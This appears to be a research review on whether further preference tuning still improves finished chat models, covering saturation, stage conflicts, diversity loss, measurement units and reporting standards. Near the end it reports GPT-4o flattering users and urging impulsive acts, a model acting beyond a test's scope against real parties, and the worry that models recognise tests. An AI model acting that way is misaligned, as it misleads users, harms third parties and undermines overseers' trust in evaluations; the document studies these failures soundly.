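Further reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3 Think's maths score and lowered its chat score, so whether a finished model can still improve depends on what the extra training rewards and what the test measures. Changing the reward and the test one at a time is the best way to tell the four explanations apart. The table shows the gain each explanation predicts when a finished model goes through another round of training.

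| Change to the extra round | Saturation | Conflict | Style | Data limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pairs of the model's own answers | Small | Small if the labels still oppose earlier tuning | Judged scores rise, checkable scores don't | Large |
| A new kind of preference | Large | Small if it opposes earlier tuning | Large only if it concerns presentation | Large if the pairs differ clearly |
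| A stronger reward model | Small | No larger than before | Larger only if it shares the judge's taste | Larger |
| Checkable tasks | Small where the model is already accurate | Normal | None, or a loss | Large if the pairs differ in correctness |

Two of these explanations are hard to refute. Saturation is relative to a particular reward, so a large gain on another reward doesn't refute it. The data explanation fits almost any success, because the data in a successful run can always be called good afterwards. It is in doubt only if clearly better preference pairs fail to improve the model.

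Sun and colleagues came close to running the test in the first row. After one round of DPO on UltraFeedback's answers, a second round on the same answers raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate by 0.1 points, while a second round on the model's own answers raised it by 12.8. The same reward model labelled both sets, so the larger gain counts against saturation as the explanation for the smaller one. Style is harder to rule out, because the model's answers averaged 2,094 characters after the round on its own answers and 1,723 after the other, and the main results include no checkable tasks.

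### Do finished models still give varied answers?

Saturation requires a model's likely answers to earn similar rewards, because tuning raises the average reward more slowly when rewards vary less. Two studies measured how much variety post-training removes.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries to fiction. They turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the distances between the vectors for the same prompt. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage.

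| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

SFT removed the most variety in both the Think and Instruct versions. Karouzos and colleagues link Think's steep loss to its SFT answers, which came from only two models. Instruct started SFT from the narrowed Think checkpoint and regained some variety from a broader set of answers. DPO then removed over a third of Instruct's remaining variety and doubled its AlpacaEval score. These results fit the variance argument, but they also show that a model can lose most of its variety before any preference tuning. Such a loss may be why Mistral-7B-Instruct, which may have had only SFT, gained so little on MT-Bench.

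Two answers can differ in meaning and be equally good, so diversity of meaning isn't the same as reward variance. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on six tasks with checkable answers, using only the correct answers. Any loss of diversity that disappeared under this restriction came from the model making fewer mistakes. This accounted for over 90% of the loss on the coding test HumanEval, about 40% on maths and 17% on IFEval. The rest was a loss of diversity among correct answers, which doesn't affect a pass-or-fail reward.

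Saturation fits easy maths well, since fewer mistakes do mean less reward variance there. On GSM8K, the base model scored 56% and Think scored 93%. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is at most p(1 − p) when the average success rate is p, so this limit fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

On harder tasks, low variance can have a different cause. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, tested 14 base models and their finished versions on three benchmarks in which a model uses tools over several turns. Each model had up to 128 attempts per task. With P_k for the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, and P_avg for its average over all k below K, their measure of how much a model benefits from retrying is

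$$S(K) = \frac{P_K - P_{\text{avg}}}{1 - P_1}$$

The "sharpening tax" is the base model's S(K) minus the finished model's S(K). At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark, so retrying usually helped the base model more. The results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, show what changed between the base and finished models.

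| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Reward doesn't vary on tasks that a model always or never solves, so reinforcement learning on the finished model's own attempts would learn almost nothing from 70% of these tasks. But only 26% are saturated. On at least 31.6% of the tasks, the base model succeeded at least once and the finished model never did. An earlier checkpoint can produce better answers for those tasks, so the limit there is the training data.

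The comparison has some weaknesses. Oh and colleagues gave the base models a simple system prompt and more lenient parsing of tool calls, but didn't use this setup for the finished models because it lowered their scores. The comparison also covers only the first and last checkpoints, so it can't show which stage caused the narrowing. Finally, it measures task success, which is not the same as preference reward.

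In a further experiment, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, on the puzzle game Sokoban. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its success rate on a single attempt from 20.7% to 46.5%, but lowered the share of puzzles it could solve within 128 attempts from 76.6% to 55.0%. A second run used the same reward and starting model, but made sampling more random on puzzles the model kept failing and less random on those it usually solved. This model solved 61.1% on a single attempt and 69.7% within 128 attempts. The ordinary run's final score was therefore well below what the model could learn from that reward.

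Researchers could test saturation more directly by sampling answers from each checkpoint and scoring them with several reward models. In the nearest result so far, Aouad and colleagues found that a finished 4-billion-parameter model's answers still differed in ways a strong reward model could use.

### Does a later stage overrule an earlier one?

The conflict explanation requires earlier preferences to survive later training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* mostly used balanced data in the early stages, but one of its experiments gave models firm preferences first. The experiment used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers. Eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B went through SFT, each with a different share of Democratic answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The resulting models ranged from always choosing the Republican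 answer to choosing the Democratic one 99% of the time. Each then went through further training, with the final stage repeated at all eleven mixes.

A second round of SFT easily replaced the old preference, and every copy became neutral at a final mix between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced mix left the copies close to where they started. The fully Republican copy became neutral only when 70% of the pairs favoured Democratic answers, and sided with Democrats at 80%. With GRPO, the same copy remained Republican even when training rewarded only Democratic answers.

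The DPO result is roughly what we would expect if old and new rewards add. A balanced set of pairs favours neither side overall, so training on it should not move the model. If 70% of pairs favour one side, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Dividing by the study's β of 0.1 gives a shift of 8.5 in log-odds. If DPO reached its exact solution, the copy that became neutral at this mix had favoured Republican answers by nearly 5,000 to 1. DPO can evidently reverse very strong preferences if enough pairs oppose them.

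GRPO probably failed for a different reason. The model had much room to improve but almost never sampled the answer that would earn the reward, so its eight answers to a question usually scored the same. A conflict with earlier training can therefore look like saturation if one measures only reward variance.

Preferences were hardest to remove when two earlier stages had taught them. After SFT and DPO on the same mix, GRPO failed to make 4 of the 11 Llama copies neutral at any final mix, along with 5 of 11 Qwen3 copies and 8 of 11 OLMo 2 copies. This setup is the study's closest match to a finished chat model, but the extra stage also added training on the original opinions. SFT's advantage may be partly due to its learning rate, which was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO. The models also only had to choose a numbered survey option, which is much simpler than writing an answer.

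Old preferences also remained recoverable after a reversal. In models tuned first toward Republican answers and then toward Democratic ones, halving the weight change from the second stage turned 59% of the Democratic answers back into Republican ones. When both stages favoured the same party, halving it flipped at most 1% of answers.

Released chat models seem to have such preferences too. When the stage-order study started from instruction-tuned versions of its three models, SFT gave almost the same results as it did from the base models, with an average difference of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO and GRPO results differed more, which the study attributes to the values the released models already had.

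Strong resistance matters only if the new data oppose the old preferences, and general-purpose data may rarely do so. *Value Drifts* found that the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF mostly take similar stances. To provide a real contrast, its synthetic dataset pairs a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, both written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO increased a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's support for immigration by 53 percentage points. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. PPO hardly changed its stance in either case.

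The data therefore largely explains why tuning on standard datasets changed little, while the uneven response to the new pairs fits the conflict explanation. Conflicting values probably don't explain Qwen2-7B-Instruct's flat result on UltraFeedback, though the dataset may still have conflicted with the model's earlier preferences about style.

### Has the model stopped moving, or only stopped improving?

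When a benchmark score stays flat, extra tuning may have barely changed the model, or it may have changed it in ways that don't raise the score. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model can keep changing. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) The researchers gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. An LLM judge scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

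With SFT, the trait usually stayed the same or faded. The few exceptions were fragile. In one setting, the optimism grew when the first training set had 24 examples, but nearly vanished by the sixth cycle when that set had 26.

DPO behaved differently. In each cycle, the latest version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. When training continued from the latest version, optimism grew or held steady in most settings, and some runs ended at an extreme. When every cycle restarted from the original model, optimism mostly didn't grow. This fits how repeated tuning works, since updates in the same direction add up only if each round starts from the model the previous round produced.

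A finished chat model can keep changing under DPO for many rounds without getting any better. In one run where the trait grew strongly, the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth cycle, although the judge's coherence score fell only a little. However, Roe and colleagues' setup made it easy for the model to keep changing. The rejected answers always came from the original model, so the two answers in each pair grew further apart as the trait strengthened. If the current model writes both answers, the contrast can shrink from round to round.

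Looking at the weights can reveal changes that a score misses. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, studied the matrices that tuning adds to a model's weights. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions of change, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

ΔW is the change to one weight matrix, σᵢ is the size of the i-th direction, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the vectors that define that direction. Across 12 settings, with Qwen and Llama models trained by DPO or GRPO, a few directions became noticeably larger than the rest, while many small ones remained.

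The team trained two models on tasks with checkable answers and split each update into its 16 largest directions and the rest. Adding only the large directions to the base model produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while adding only the small ones changed its behaviour little. When the team combined the large directions from one run with the small ones from another, the resulting model behaved like the one trained in the run that supplied the large directions.

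The small directions still mattered during training. A model restricted to the large ones improved less than a fully trained model, especially on unfamiliar problems. Training restricted to the small directions brought little visible gain. An extra round could therefore change how a model handles unusual requests while barely changing its score on its main benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked how evenly the change was spread across directions. The change became concentrated early in training, then spread out a little before its spread stabilised. The weights could still have been changing after that, because doubling every σᵢ would leave the spread the same. The researchers did not test an extra round of tuning on an already-aligned model.

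A simpler test of whether the model is changing is its KL divergence from the model at the start of the round. If the divergence stays near zero while the score is flat, the training signal is weak, as saturation predicts, although badly chosen pairs can have the same effect. If the divergence grows while the score stays flat, style, a poor reward model or likelihood displacement would be better explanations.

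### An experiment on one model family

A single experiment that starts from successive checkpoints of the same model could settle most of these disputes. Olmo 3 7B Instruct is a good choice because its data and its checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning are all public.

Comparing different models with similar scores isn't enough, because equal scores don't guarantee that two models will respond equally to the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical SFT, all six scored within about a point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The same DPO on UltraFeedback then cut the refusal rate for harmful requests by 32.2 points in the copy that had finished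 on web text, but by 24.0 points in the one that had finished on safety text. This difference nearly disappeared when they started from a checkpoint with about 4 trillion tokens of training, so it may be small in a fully trained model.

Each of the three Olmo checkpoints would go through DPO on its own answers and, separately, on a fixed set of answers from other models. The same reward model would label both sets, which avoids the confound in the *SimPO* comparison. Repeating the runs with a weaker and a stronger reward model would test the prediction in the third row of the table.

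Researchers could also use the public checkpoints to test conflict directly. They could use the prior reward from Olmo's own DPO to sort the new pairs into those that agree with the earlier tuning and those that oppose it. As a control, they would train the SFT checkpoint on the same pairs, since it has had no preference tuning. With three checkpoints, two sources of answers, two reward models and two kinds of pair, the experiment would have 24 combinations, or 72 runs with three random seeds each.

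The runs should be compared at equal KL divergence from their starting checkpoints, because the same β doesn't move every model equally far. In the two-answer example, raising the log-odds of the better answer by 1 produces a KL divergence of 0.11 if they start at 0, 0.08 if they start at −2, and 0.03 if they start at 2. A model that seems to gain less may therefore have moved less, and plotting each score against KL divergence would show whether that explains the difference.

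Style and substance need separate scores. An LLM judge could compare the models' answers twice, once as written and once after another model has rewritten them all as plain prose of similar length. The drop in win rate would roughly measure how much style contributed. Tasks with checkable answers would measure substance, and repeated attempts at each task would show whether the model can no longer find rarer solutions.

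Existing studies cover part of this design.

| Starting checkpoint | Other models' answers | Its own answers | Opposing preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | Filled | Filled | Filled for opinions |
| After SFT and DPO | Filled for a few models | Filled for a few models | Filled for survey answers |
| After SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Released chat model with an unknown history | Filled | Filled | Partly filled |

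Sun and colleagues fill the first two columns for SFT-only models and for the same models after a round of DPO, and they also tested a released Llama model. *Value Drifts* and the stage-order study fill most of the last column. The stage-order study also started from released models but gave them another round of SFT first, so the last column's cell for released models is only partly filled.

The row for models with a known history of all three stages appears to be empty, although these models are the most like modern chat models. Even the filled cells rarely include results at matched KL divergence or separate scores for style and substance. Most results in the first two columns are win rates from an LLM judge.

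The experiment should also use more than one tuning method. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, an older preference loss, a second round on Llama's own answers lowered its win rate from 28.9 to 12.7, whereas the same sequence with DPO had produced the large gain. Repeating the main runs on Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before preference tuning, would show whether the order of stages matters.

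## How to measure alignment progress when gains shrink

Whether an already-aligned model gains less from extra tuning can depend on the unit used to measure the gain. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 6.2% to 18.2% for SFT-only Llama 3 8B and from 26.0% to 40.3% for Llama-3-Instruct. The Instruct model gained more in percentage points (14.3 against 12.0) but only about half as much in log-odds (0.65 against 1.21).

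### Points and log-odds

Odds are wins per loss. The SFT-only model went from 0.066 wins per loss to 0.222, a factor of 3.4, while the Instruct model went from 0.351 to 0.675, a factor of 1.9. The gain in log-odds is the logarithm of that factor:

$$\log\frac{0.182/0.818}{0.062/0.938} = 1.21, \qquad \log\frac{0.403/0.597}{0.260/0.740} = 0.65$$

The two units give different results because a small shift Δ in log-odds moves a win rate *p* by about p(1 − p)Δ. That multiplier is 0.058 at a win rate of 6.2% and 0.19 at 26%, so the same shift adds over three times as many percentage points for the model that starts higher. To match the SFT-only model's log-odds gain of 1.21, Llama-3-Instruct would have had to reach a win rate of 54%.

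Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the gap in reward between them. Log-odds are therefore better for measuring how much tuning improved a model's answers, while percentage points of win rate are better for measuring how many more comparisons the model now wins, which may be what a developer deciding on a release wants to know.

| DPO gain | SFT-only, points | Instruct, points | SFT-only, log-odds | Instruct, log-odds |
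|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 1.21 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 10.3 | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 9.1 | 3.7 | 2.18 | 0.30 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the Instruct models gain more than the SFT-only models in percentage points. In log-odds, Llama-Instruct gains clearly less than its SFT-only counterpart, and the two Mistral models nearly tie. The gaps on Arena-Hard widen, but log-odds exaggerate differences between win rates near zero. SFT-only Mistral started at 1.3%, which is equivalent to six or seven wins in 500. If it had started at 2.0%, its log-odds gain would have been 1.74 instead of 2.18.

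Converting a length-controlled win rate to log-odds is also only approximate, because the rate averages results over 805 instructions of very different difficulty. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of winning on half the prompts and a 51% chance on the rest, for an average of 26%. If its log-odds rise by 1 on every prompt, the average rises to 38%, which converts to a gain of only 0.57 in log-odds. Averaging can therefore understate a gain, but it would have to understate Llama-3-Instruct's gain by about twice as much as the SFT-only model's to close the gap between them. The regression behind the length-controlled rate already uses log-odds, so publishing its estimate for each model would avoid the problem.

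A gain that is smaller in points is sometimes smaller in log-odds too. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) ran DPO on an SFT-only Llama 8B model from the Tülu 3 project and on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, using the same reward model to label the pairs for both. With UltraFeedback, the Tülu model gained 21.3 points (1.08 in log-odds) and the Mistral model 11.6 (0.53). With Magpie-Air, a dataset of stronger answers, the gains were 29.6 points (1.42) and 14.5 (0.65). The Mistral model's smaller gain therefore isn't an artefact of the unit, but earlier training may not be the reason for it, because the two models come from different families.

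### When a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark can also make gains look small if its scores bunch together near the top. Meng and colleagues applied nine tuning methods to Llama-3-Instruct, and with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting models all scored between 7.9 and 8.3 on MT-Bench. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.9% to 44.7%. When the methods were applied to the SFT-only model instead, the MT-Bench scores spanned 1.1 points rather than 0.4.

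Versions of Llama-3-Instruct tuned with these methods scored about the same on MT-Bench but differed widely on AlpacaEval 2, where the judges could still tell them apart, whether by substance or style. A flat score is therefore weak evidence of saturation unless the benchmark can still detect a known improvement at the same level. Researchers could check this by also testing a model that is clearly better than the one they are tuning.

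Changing the judge can turn a small loss into a small gain. DPO lowered Llama-3-Instruct's MT-Bench score by 0.1 with GPT-4 as the judge but raised it by 0.1 with GPT-4 Turbo. The choice of judge affected the score far more than DPO did, since the model scored 8.1 with GPT-4 and 6.9 with GPT-4 Turbo before DPO.

### Opponents and baselines

Published scores for the same model differ a great deal. *SimPO* reports a length-controlled win rate of 17.1% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 before extra tuning, while Matrenok and colleagues report about 27%, which is about as high as the model scored in *SimPO* after DPO tuning (26.8%). Differences in sampling settings, prompt format or the judge probably explain the gap between the two baseline scores. A gain is meaningful only if the same team measured both models in the same way.

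The choice of baseline also matters within a single paper. Matrenok and colleagues tested both the original Mistral-Instruct and a copy after SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers, which cut its win rate from 27.2% to 13.4%. Their best DPO model scored 38.8%, which is 11.6 points above the original model but 25.4 above the SFT copy. More than half of the 25.4-point gap came from the damage done by SFT. Such damage probably also distorted the Mistral-Instruct results of Saeidi and colleagues.

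The opponent should be about as good as the model under test. With *n* independent win-or-lose verdicts, the standard error of a model's log-odds is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

With 805 prompts, the standard error of the log-odds of winning is 0.07 at a win rate of 50% and 0.16 at 5%. The simplest good opponent for a tuned model is its own starting checkpoint, because 50% then means no change and the two models are usually close enough in quality to keep the win rate near 50%. A fixed outside opponent is still useful for comparing models across papers, so researchers should report win rates against both.

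### Noise and the best of many runs

As gains shrink, noise can easily exceed them. Matrenok and colleagues report standard errors of up to 1.8 points for raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates, or a 95% margin of error of up to about 3.5 points. A true win rate of 52% against the starting checkpoint is two points above even, and shrinking the margin of error to two points would take about 2,400 independent prompts, three times as many as AlpacaEval 2 has.

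Only repeated training runs can reveal how much results vary between runs, and using more prompts doesn't reduce that variation. The same team used three random seeds and reported error bars. On LeetCode programming problems, SimPO raised the Tülu model's score from 20.9% to 22.3%, with an error bar of 1.4 points, so the gain could easily be zero. DPO's score of 30.2%, with the same error bar, was clearly better.

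Tuning the settings biases the reported score upward. If a team tries nine equally good settings and reports the highest score, that score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. With a standard deviation of one point, a useless extra round of preference tuning would appear to gain 1.5 points. Matrenok and colleagues guarded against this by choosing settings on one set of prompts and measuring rewards on another. They also searched equally for every method, training 225 models for each.

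### Gains that conceal losses

Matrenok and colleagues also explain why published results may not predict what a developer would gain from the same method. When they tested different β values, they got the highest rewards by training on good answers from another model with a very weak penalty, β = 0.003. They say papers tend to get their best results with this combination because it suits narrow tasks, especially when researchers can search for the settings that happen to work. They don't expect it to be stable in a large training pipeline, where developers must preserve many skills and typically use a β closer to 0.1.

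A finished model has more skills to lose, because its developer has usually trained it on maths, code, safety and long conversations as well as general chat. A chat benchmark tests only some of these. Meng and colleagues would have missed Llama-3-Instruct's large drop in GSM8K score after DPO if they had tested only chat.

Researchers can compare tuning methods more cleanly by starting from an SFT-only model whose training history is public. The Tülu checkpoint meets that condition, but Mistral-Instruct, the team's other starting model, does not. However, researchers can't use SFT-only models to measure how much of a finished model's training an extra round of tuning would undo. For that, they need finished models with public earlier checkpoints, such as Olmo 3, and a test for each skill that earlier stages taught.

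### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the most public failure of preference measurement so far. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

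OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

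A made-up example shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while user feedback scores it 2 points above. If the first change gives user feedback 20% of the total weight, the flattering answer is behind by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the second raises that weight to 40%, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2. With β = 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the exact solution gives the flattering answer 2% of the time after the first change and 88% after the second.

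OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which cover maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the users' response.

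The A/B test was not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in such tests, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that learned to please raters would tend to do well on the test whether or not its advice had improved. The same problem arises when LLM judges both label the training pairs and grade the resulting model.

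By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to hands-on testing.

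OpenAI describes each update as new post-training from a pretrained model, so this one may not strictly have been an extra round on a finished model. It is still a clear example of a mature chat model that scored well with the people who tried it but got worse in a way its developer cared about.

### What preference scores leave out

A preference score is relative, so a model can beat its predecessor 60% of the time while both give dangerous advice. A win rate near 50% also does not prove that alignment has stopped improving, because the new model may have fixed a problem that the test prompts do not cover.

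Rare failures are also hard to detect from averages. If a model gave no harmful answers on 805 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.37% at 95% confidence, even if the prompts were a fair sample of real use. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each had sent one request a week, a failure rate of 0.37% would have meant almost two million harmful answers a week.

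Comparing single chat answers tests even less of a model's behaviour as an agent, when it takes a series of actions with software tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, which a high win rate for its chat answers would not have revealed.

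Developers therefore need other evidence when they judge the risk from a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several kinds of evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities they could use without being noticed, and that severe, hidden misalignment is unlikely given Anthropic's alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in those tests less reassuring.

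METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report's evidence fell well short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assesses the company's evidence without independently testing the models.

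Low risk and good alignment need to be measured separately. A model that can't do much harm may be low-risk even if preference tuning has taught it little beyond pleasant answers. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that abilities useful for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. Smaller gains on AlpacaEval don't show whether alignment is keeping up with those abilities.

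### A reporting standard

Most of these problems are easy to avoid if researchers plan for them before training. The middle column below lists what a study of extra preference tuning should report. The last column applies that list to DPO on Llama-3-Instruct, one of the best-documented runs on a finished model.

| Item | What to report | What Meng and colleagues provide |
|---|---|---|
| Starting stage | Every earlier training stage and its data, or a plain statement that these are unknown | They say the history is unknown |
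| Data source | Who wrote the answers, who labelled them, and any overlap with earlier training | The model's own answers, labelled by PairRM; overlap unknown |
| Distance moved | KL divergence from the starting checkpoint | Curves for SFT-only Mistral in the main paper |
| Judges | At least two from different developers, neither used to label the training pairs | GPT-4 Turbo, plus GPT-4 on MT-Bench |
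| Style | Win rates before and after adjusting for length and formatting | Adjustment for length only |
| Checkable skills | Accuracy on maths, code, instructions and facts | Six academic tests |
| Regressions | Every score that fell, next to the main result | The maths loss, in the appendix |
| Repeated runs | At least three seeds, with settings chosen on separate prompts | One score per method in the main results |

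Researchers should measure KL divergence on the tuned model's own answers and report whether the figure is per answer or per token. Meng and colleagues measured it on the chosen answers from a held-out dataset. That can give a very different figure, since tuning may change the model's usual answers a lot while hardly affecting the probability it assigns to the dataset's answers.

To show that gains shrink, researchers also need an earlier checkpoint of the same model as a control, compared at equal KL divergence. They should report win rates in both percentage points and log-odds. If the two units rank the models differently, researchers can still report which model won more additional comparisons and which moved further on the judge's scale, but they shouldn't conclude that either gained more overall.

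Groups that can't do three runs from each of several checkpoints should first test the untouched model in the same setup and add at least one checkable test of a skill that the new data don't cover. Neither requires extra training, and together they would have exposed the misleading SFT baseline and the lost maths ability described above.
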